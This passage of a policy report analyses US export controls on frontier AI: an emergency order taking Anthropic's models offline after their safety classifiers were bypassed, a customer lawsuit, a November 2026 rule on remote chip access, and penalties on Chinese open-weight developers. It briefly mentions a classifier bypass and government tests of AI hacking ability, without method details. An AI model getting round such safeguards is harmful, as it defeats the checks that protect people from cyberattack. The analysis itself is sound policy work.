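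OpenAI called the government reviews unsustainable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Officials can use testing to determine whether a model is too dangerous for general release, but not to decide which companies should have it first. If the government approves only one of two competing banks, it gives that bank an advantage.

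The government can reply that some organisations need a powerful hacking model earlier than others. An electricity company could use it to find flaws in its systems before criminals get the same abilities. Officials may also know more than OpenAI about an organisation's foreign connections. These reasons support letting officials help choose the first users, but they would be more convincing if the government published its criteria and let organisations appeal.

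The executive order had proposed much the same arrangement, with early government access followed by release to jointly chosen partners. OpenAI was therefore following something like the voluntary system before the deadline for agencies to design it, just after two of its main competitor's models went offline.

### Arguments over the order

The case for the order starts from Anthropic's own description of its models. If Mythos 5 is better at hacking than almost any human, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of classifiers, then a way to bypass the classifiers is serious even if the first person to use it finds little. The shutdown was also easy to undo. Anthropic restored public access in less than three weeks, while the harm from a major cyberattack could have lasted much longer.

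Critics answer that cutting off Fable 5 protected nobody from abilities that other models already offered. This objection is good if the danger was limited to what Amazon had found, but weaker if Amazon's technique could have led to something worse. The government had to judge whether it could before Anthropic had finished its tests. Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases, but he wanted third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism, neither of which came with the letter.

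The scope of the order is harder to defend. It covered foreigners in every country, and it included Mythos 5, which was distributed separately and was no more dangerous because someone had found a way around Fable 5's classifiers. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their systems lost access to it. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights could also lock out some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the problem, because they were foreign.

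A nationality rule does little to stop a determined spy unless the developer can verify identities, and Anthropic could not. A narrower order might have been easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in another country under a false name, but he could also get around a nationality rule by pretending to be American.

Some people suspected a political motive. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said Anthropic could easily resolve the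 matter. The quick settlement fits his account better than a campaign to ruin the company, but officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have a friendlier firm.

Apart from the dispute over whether online use is an export, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence without identifying any military intelligence use that the models made possible. It also considers whether the Treasury's sanctions powers would have given the government a stronger legal basis, since sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It concludes that they would have been an even weaker basis, partly because the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

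Members of Congress also objected to the procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, lawmakers called the order a significant new use of export powers and questioned what it meant for other developers. Kessler later confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, as they do licence applications, and said the law did not require them to. He is probably right that a slower process would have defeated the purpose of an emergency order, but the government could have acted on Friday night and still consulted the other departments on Monday.

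### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government over it in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and the company lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

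Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no entry on the control list covered access to a cloud-hosted model, and that Fable 5's answers were informational materials. The last argument faced a difficulty because the protection for informational materials is in the sanctions statute, and Lutnick had relied on export law.

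CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to block enforcement in the meantime. The company described its losses as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that competitors would pull ahead while it waited. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asks in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

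The court did not answer any of these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims in early July, days after the government withdrew the order. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026) that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption.

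This could happen again. Officials could use a legally doubtful power several times before a judge ruled on it, because an export order can cost a developer so much each day that it will usually prefer negotiating to suing, and a customer has little reason to continue an expensive lawsuit once the government lifts the order.

### How much one case can show about the lever

The order shows that the US government can get a closed American model offline within hours and obtain changes before the model returns. Anthropic was unusually easy to pressure because it could switch the models off itself, it was subject to American criminal law, and a long shutdown would have threatened its share sale. Adopting a stricter classifier was a small concession compared with risking prosecution or the share sale.

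The case is a poor test of deterrence, because Anthropic had no reason to expect the penalty when it released the models. BIS had never demanded a licence for a hosted model, and Trump had just promised a voluntary system. The order changed the terms of Fable 5's second release, but any effect on first releases can only be judged from what developers did later.

GPT-5.6 is the more relevant example for that purpose, since the government intervened before OpenAI released the model. The treatment of Anthropic probably made OpenAI take the request more seriously. But OpenAI already cooperated with government testers and might have agreed to a short delay anyway, so nobody outside the company can say how much difference the threat made.

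It is also uncertain whether the government needed an export order to get the new classifier. According to Sacks, officials had already asked politely and failed. According to Anthropic, the company disagreed about how serious a minor fault was, then fixed it with the government's help. If officials had sent a written request with a public one-week deadline, the response would have shown which account was closer to the truth, and hospitals and software companies would have kept their tools in the meantime.

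### The review framework and later models

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until 1 August to set the threshold for covered models and design the voluntary review. By late June, HSF Kramer had found no published procedures or standards. In July, the Congressional Research Service noted that Trump had not defined a covered frontier model or explained how agencies would pay for some of the work. The public might not learn much even from a finished threshold, because the NSA's tests are classified.

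Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases and treated the executive order as the current framework. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order. This threat to use export powers against future models makes the review much less voluntary than the order's text suggests.

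Unlike the June letter, this threat gives a developer a way to avoid a penalty, which is to submit its model for review. But Kessler did not say what would happen if the government found a problem on the thirtieth day, or whether a developer that had cooperated could still receive a letter. Anthropic received a letter even though it had given officials a preview.

BIS has not turned the June order into a general rule for models. The rule it issued in November 2026, as Katten describes it, covers chips and the data centres that use them. BIS could therefore act against a model by private letter again, and outsiders might not hear of it unless the developer or an official disclosed it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government increasingly made major policy this way instead of through public rules that apply equally to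 everyone. By then BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone to its public Entity List, the longest gap since 2008.

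## Rules on where chips are installed and who may use them remotely

The rule BIS issued in November 2026 was public and applied to the whole data-centre industry, unlike the June order against Anthropic. Its main restriction depends on who uses the chips, whereas earlier rules mostly depended on where the chips were going and who was buying them.

These tests can produce different results for the same data centre. Suppose an American company runs one in Malaysia and rents the chips to a Chinese lab. Officials will treat the site as Malaysian if they go by location, American if they go by the owner's headquarters, and Chinese if they go by the user's headquarters.

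The choice of test also affects where companies build. When a government restricts chips only by location, companies can build just outside the restricted area. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because Chinese companies could rent chips there that they could not buy at home. A test based on the owner's headquarters lets favoured companies build in places where their competitors can't. If the test is based on the user's headquarters, an operator gains little by moving from Malaysia to Norway, because the same customers will need a licence in both.

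### The Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps and security conditions

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 based its restrictions on both where chips would be installed and where their owner was headquartered. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but relaxed the requirement for some countries more than others.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No licence for companies based and headquartered within the group |
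| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval up to a cap for each country |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |

The cap for most countries in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. Under a separate allowance, each small buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

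Large cloud companies from the United States and partner countries could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in those countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country elsewhere. A company with 100,000 chips could have placed at most 25,000 outside those countries, spread across at least four others. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A country like Malaysia could still have had data centres, but none of these companies could have made it the main site for its chips.

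A few months earlier, BIS had begun offering easier access in return for stronger security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a programme, open to data centres from October 2024, that let operators who met strict physical and cybersecurity standards receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule applied the same idea to storing closed model weights abroad. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that BIS would have judged licence applications by the destination, the recipient, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the security measures the recipient accepted.

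These conditions were meant to stop theft. A developer that met all of them could still have offered its model to the public with no safeguards, and one that published its weights would not have needed secure storage.

Morrison Foerster links BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule to protests from the industry and from allied governments. The rule had put allies such as Poland and Portugal in the same group as countries that had no alliance with the United States. When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it replaced the caps with warnings. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told suppliers to treat a data centre's training of AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag, because the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS could add a foreign company that did such training to the Entity List, but it set no limit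 on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

### Negotiated access for the Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with governments individually. In May 2025, during the president's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42, an Emirati technology company, would build. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to protect chips from diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Press reports described a draft agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

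Saudi Arabia sought similar access for Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At a conservative 54,000 TPP per chip, each company's limit is about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years. The department said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

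BIS gave the UAE better terms by regulation in July 2026, and the November rule preserved them. Legal 500 reports that most transfers of advanced AI chips to or within the country still need a licence, but with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of pre-approved entities. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia, also has a presumption of approval, but no equivalent of the UAE's list.

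Such deals let American officials ask for things that a general rule could not easily require, such as investment in the United States. They also give the host government something to lose if chips go missing. But a state that has spent billions on a campus for American chips is a major customer as well as a dependent one, and stopping deliveries would hurt Nvidia as well as the UAE. Pre-approved companies in the Gulf must still obey the limits on serving Chinese customers that BIS introduced in November.

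### The November 2026 rule and its starting date

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Reports give different dates because BIS announced the rule several days before the Federal Register published it. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, and the text went on public display on the 16th. Several law firms summarized the rule that week, when the 19th was still only the expected date. Morrison Foerster and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) confirm that the Federal Register published the rule on the 19th. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

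BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect America's lead in AI.

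The main restriction is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips in a group. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Legal 500 takes this to mean BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that BIS has not explained what factors it will weigh.

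Anyone who holds the chips must comply, even if somebody else imported them. A manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building Nvidia chips into a foreign server, because the *de minimis* test for foreign goods doesn't apply when it knows the server is meant for a restricted use. BIS can also require a licence for a particular data centre it considers too risky by sending an "is informed" letter under the new section.

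### What 12 million TPP means in chips

An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can therefore provide a Chinese company with up to 757 H100s. For the Blackwell B200, the maximum is 333 chips, because 12 million ÷ 36,000 is 333.3. National Law Review has made the same calculation for other products.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number that exceeds the limit |
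|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small amount of computing power for a frontier developer. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, typical of a large training run, a developer would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese lab could still use a cluster just below the limit to fine-tune an existing model or answer customers' questions.

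With such a low limit, a lab would have to spread its work over many sites to train a large model without a licence. BIS anticipated this by adding up the chips in "linked data centers", which are sites connected by a physical or digital network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Kuala Lumpur and 400 in Jakarta needs a licence if it runs the two sites as one system, because the total is then 800, but not if the sites are truly separate.

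The rule is less clear about separate customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each is far below the limit, but together they exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the text on whether the operator must count their chips together. If it must, a large cloud company could cross the limit by having many small Chinese customers.

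### What suppliers and operators must find out

A chip supplier rarely knows who rents the chips after delivery, so BIS made it risky for suppliers not to find out. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" already includes being aware that something is highly probable. Under the November rule, a supplier should also obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in restricted countries. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

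Operators may also have to check who their customers serve. BIS says the limit covers computing power that a data centre provides to an unrestricted company that is training models for a restricted one, taking part in the training or "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (the rule's wording, as quoted by Holland & Knight). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the administration now uses instead of AI. If a Dutch software company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese bank, its data centre could therefore need a licence.

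Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define a significant volume here, although 12 million TPP is the natural reading. Legal 500 points out that BIS also did not say what happens to an operator whose application is still pending. Such an operator may have to choose between cutting off a customer and risking its supply of American chips.

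BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" an entity headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says this always included chips for a data centre where such an entity used more than half of the computing power, even if someone else owned the data centre. It told companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier deals "contestable", and the objection seems fair, since BIS had for years told businesses that renting out computing power was not an export, and companies could reasonably have relied on that advice.

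The new limit has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. A Chinese social media company could use thousands of H100s in Thailand to rank videos, but it couldn't also run a chatbot on them.

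Chips in the United States are outside section 744.24 because nobody has exported them. National Law Review notes that the rule therefore does not, by its terms, cover computing power rented from an American data centre. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia could look for replacements in Virginia, where American officials could monitor it more easily. Some data-centre business could therefore return to the United States, though American operators might refuse such customers because of other rules or the political risk.

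### Five countries and an exemption for American owners

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever will use them. BIS says the risk of diversion in these countries is higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others to the list. According to National Law Review, BIS will review applications case by case and consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

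Malaysian and Singaporean buyers now face a less favourable review than Saudi buyers, for whom BIS presumes approval. The difference probably results partly from the Gulf states' negotiations with the United States. This difference also gives the governments of the five countries a reason to tighten their own controls. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister announced shortly before the rule came out that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

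Chip exports to the five countries need no licence if the company receiving or using the chips is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. The exporter must then send BIS monthly reports on the chips, their recipients and any further end users. The exemption gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage. Microsoft could equip a new data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waited for a licence. As a result, more of the region's computing power will probably belong to American companies, which the US government can more easily control, even if the total amount built stays the same.

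The exemption covers only the licence for these five destinations. WilmerHale found no exception for American operators in section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a licence to provide a Chinese customer with more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that Trump has talked about restricting data centres that US companies operate abroad, although it is unclear whether this will become policy.

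BIS also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Possible measures include restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips, a worse position in the US export control system, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the companies involved. An import restriction could hurt producers outside AI, such as furniture makers and farmers, so a government might fear it more than the loss of a few data centres. All five countries trade substantially with the United States and most are on friendly terms with it, which Drezner's theory suggests would make them easier to persuade than an adversary. But BIS did not say how much evasion a government could tolerate before being penalised. A government that can't tell what would satisfy American officials may focus on negotiating with them instead of inspecting data centres.

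### A Chinese firm renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese firm rents 700 H100s from a Malaysian operator. The total is about 11.1 million TPP, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. But if the operator has only 1,200 of these chips, the firm is using 58 per cent of the operator's computing power, and BIS would apply its reading of the older rule. If the operator has 10,000 chips, neither restriction applies to the rental. The operator would still need a licence to import more chips into Malaysia, whoever was going to rent them.

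If the firm wants 1,000 H100s, the total rises to 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence to provide them. BIS would consider the application case by case, but would presumably refuse to let the firm buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

Renting matters even more for newer chips, because the November rule restricts it much less than other rules restrict buying. BIS applies a presumption of denial to any sale of B200s to a Chinese company, wherever they would be installed. The same company can rent up to 333 B200s abroad without a licence if it is not the data centre's main customer, and the operator can apply for permission to provide more.

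### A lab that moves its headquarters to Singapore

A Chinese lab cannot avoid the 12 million TPP limit by opening a Singapore subsidiary, because its ultimate parent is still in China. It might instead make a Singapore company the parent and move its managers there, as the Chinese-founded start-up Manus moved to Singapore in 2025. If the move is real, the lab is no longer headquartered in a restricted country, and the limit should not apply.

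BIS requires the checks on ownership and control to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", a phrase National Law Review quotes. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If the lab's founders stayed in Beijing and kept most of the votes, a data centre operator would have good reason to treat the lab as Chinese. If they moved to Singapore but kept Chinese investors with minority stakes, its status would be much less certain, and a cautious operator might turn the lab away.

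Even if the lab moved entirely to Singapore, it would still face restrictions. Singapore is one of the five countries, so the lab would need a licence to import its own advanced chips. It could instead rent chips there from an American company, but if it sold its models to customers in China, the data centre could again need a licence. An American lab that moved to Singapore would be worse off, because it would lose the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

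The headquarters test also applies to companies that design chips. Holland & Knight point out that designers from many countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule and must get BIS approval before a factory can supply them without a licence. A chip designer with a California office and a parent company in Tel Aviv could therefore face restrictions that a wholly American competitor does not.

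### An American cloud company serving a Chinese open-weight model

An American cloud company can run one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on its own chips in Frankfurt and sell access to German manufacturers. The November rule depends on who receives the computing power, not where the model was trained. Because the users are German and the operator is American, the company would not need a licence under section 744.24, even if it used 10,000 chips.

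The position would change if Alibaba paid the cloud company to run the model for Alibaba's own customers. The cloud company would then be providing computing power "for" a Chinese company, and a licence would be needed above 12 million TPP. It would also have to count computing power it provided to Chinese companies operating in Germany. A revenue-sharing deal would be harder to classify, because Alibaba would earn money from each use of the chips without controlling them or choosing the customers.

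Section 744.24 would not apply if the same model ran in Virginia. The rule therefore does little to stop a Chinese developer that gives its model away from reaching users around the world through American companies. It might even encourage Chinese labs to publish their weights, since a lab that cannot rent enough chips to serve foreign customers can let American cloud companies serve them.

### Whether safe release affects access to chips

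The conditions stated in section 744.24 concern the amount of computing power, where the user is headquartered and what the supplier knows. None refers to safety testing or safeguards. BIS justified the rule by the danger that foreign actors would use advanced AI for weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation, but it did not make access depend on what a developer did to prevent such uses. As under the older chip rules, a Chinese lab does not gain access by being careful, and a French lab can rent as many chips in Norway as it can afford even if it is reckless.

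The rule might affect a French lab's release decision by accident. If the lab published its weights, it could be almost certain that some Chinese company would download them. Under a literal reading of the rule, publication could count as providing a model to a restricted company, and the Norwegian data centre would need a licence to let the lab use more than 757 H100s. BIS probably did not intend this reading, since it would cover nearly every large open-weight developer that trains outside the United States. If BIS did enforce it, the restriction would apply no matter how thoroughly the lab had tested the model.

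Case-by-case review gives BIS more room to consider safety deliberately. BIS could approve a Chinese lab's use of 5,000 chips in Malaysia on condition that the lab tested its models and delayed publishing any that failed. But the data-centre operator would hold the licence, so it would have to find out what the lab was training and persuade the lab to wait. If the lab refused, the operator could cut off its access to the chips but could not stop it from publishing weights it had already copied to China.

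## Penalties on foreign developers and on open-weight releases

A lab in Beijing can post a model's weights online without asking the US government, and US export law generally does not cover weights once they are published. US or EU officials who consider the release reckless can restrict what the developer buys and earns, or what their own citizens do with the model. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a useful test of these powers because government testers measured the model's capabilities shortly before its weights were due to be published.

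### What the testers found in Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two hacking tests by the British and American government institutes. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 known browser vulnerabilities. K3 scored 32 per cent, while the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 24 per cent.

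The second test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave K3 initial access and let it try ten times. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The two strongest closed models completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts.

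The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in deliberately, so the result suggests only that K3 could attack a small, badly protected network once someone had given it access. But the comparison with closed models probably understates how useful K3 was to criminals, because the closed models' safeguards were turned off only for the tests and K3's own safeguards were weak.

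Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot could take legal action against a company that breaks the licence's terms, but a ransomware gang would ignore them.

### Putting a developer on the Entity List

BIS has put AI developers on the Entity List since at least October 2019, when it added SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Neither decision was based on how a company released its models.

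Zhipu kept releasing open-weight models. It raised more than $500m in a Hong Kong share sale in January 2026, and in June it published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use or alter it, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee (2026) describes a newer Zhipu model that the US standards agency NIST called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. According to the report, an American developer found the model about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The developer's finding deserves some caution because the committees want tougher rules and do not name the developer in their summary.

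A listing restricts what people may send to Zhipu, but Americans can still download its models. The listing also adds little to the chip controls, which already make it hard for any Chinese company to buy advanced American chips. Its added effect comes mostly from the loss of ordinary American equipment and software, and from suppliers and partners who prefer to avoid a listed company.

Zhipu's case is a poor test of whether the threat of a listing could deter a release, because BIS never offered to delist the company if it became more careful. Moonshot had more to lose in July 2026. In April, a House committee report had urged the Commerce Department to consider listing it along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But the proposed reason was copying American models, so delaying K3 for more safety work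 would not have addressed the complaint.

### Treasury sanctions on developers and hosting companies

Full blocking sanctions would harm a developer much more than an Entity List entry, because they would cut it off from American customers, banks and investors. In December 2021, days before SenseTime planned to sell shares in Hong Kong, Treasury used a milder measure and barred Americans from investing in the company. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740m before the end of the month.

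The US Treasury has used blocking sanctions against companies that rent servers to cybercriminals. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the LockBit ransomware gang. In July Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. Aeza tried to keep operating through other companies, and in November Treasury sanctioned a British firm it described as an Aeza front.

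Sanctions on criminal hosts could make a large open-weight model harder to misuse. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of 18 H100s. Few gangs own that much hardware, so many would need a host willing to rent it to them. But Moonshot does not depend on criminal hosts, so sanctions on them would not have given it a reason to delay.

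It is less clear whether Treasury could stop people from using published weights. In August 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, an open-source program that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, but soon told Americans they could still copy the code and post it online. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the parts of the program that nobody could alter or control were not property, so Treasury could not block them. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

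Treasury would have a stronger case for restricting a model whose developer still licenses it. If it blocked Moonshot, an American company could no longer pay for a K3 licence, and an American website would probably have to take down Moonshot's official page. A student who got a free copy from somebody else would have a much better defence, especially since the sanctions statute protects informational materials.

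### Bans on foreign models

Governments have been quicker to restrict the use of Chinese AI than to punish its developers. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app. DeepSeek then stopped sending Korean users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate, and downloads resumed in April.

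The South Korean case shows that a market restriction can change a developer's behaviour, at least on privacy. The restriction worked on an app that DeepSeek operated and wanted Koreans to use, but people in South Korea and Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights from other websites and run them without the company's involvement.

The United States can also ban foreign software from its whole market. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its technology supply-chain rules against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, first stopping new sales and then updates. Antivirus software quickly becomes unreliable without updates, so the ban also affected existing customers. A downloaded AI model, by contrast, keeps working without its developer. Fear of prosecution could still keep most American companies from using a banned model, but the ban would not stop a hacker in another country.

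By late November 2026, the US government had not banned Chinese models from the American market. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, a Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. The Defense Department and other agencies also ban Chinese models from their systems, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. These bans have gaps. In September, Reuters found an Alibaba model on a US government website for searching proposed regulations.

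The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites Axios reports that officials considered further penalties, including blacklisting Chinese labs and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. In November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Reuters says US officials had "stopped short" of punishing Chinese AI companies. That seems right about punishment for open-weight releases and copying, but Zhipu had already been on the Entity List for nearly two years.

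On 20 November, the House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A government ban by itself would do little harm to a Chinese developer. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its few Chinese models through American providers. If Alibaba earns nothing from that arrangement, under a ban it would mainly lose prestige and the chance of later sales.

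The threat of a market ban may become stronger as Chinese developers start charging more. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that expects to collect fees from American companies has more to lose from a ban.

These bans can affect a release only if the developer also knows how to avoid being banned. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough legal risk to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models while letting the large cloud companies keep serving those models. That could reduce the models' use in banks and hospitals, but it would give Moonshot no reason to add safeguards, because its models would remain under suspicion with or without them.

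### Penalties for unauthorised distillation

American officials have been more willing to threaten Chinese labs over distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) than over unsafe releases. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American models and promised to help companies coordinate against these campaigns, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property this way.

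Representative Bill Huizenga's proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would make such penalties more routine. Under the April draft, the government would identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract capabilities from American models, then consider them for the Entity List and for sanctions under the president's emergency economic powers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection by late July, according to a report in Taiwan by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

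Critics quoted in the Taiwanese report object that the bill relies too heavily on whether someone broke an AI company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so Anthropic or OpenAI could widen the grounds for a federal penalty by rewriting its rules. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence against each accused company. This would be a sensible protection, because much of the evidence will come from American labs that compete with the accused.

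The bill would penalise developers for how they train a model, whether or not they release it. A lab could face sanctions for copying Claude even if it kept the result to itself, but it could publish a dangerous model it had trained without copying and not risk a penalty. The bill might still reduce the number of powerful open-weight models if developers can only afford to build them by copying.

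### The European Union's power over market access

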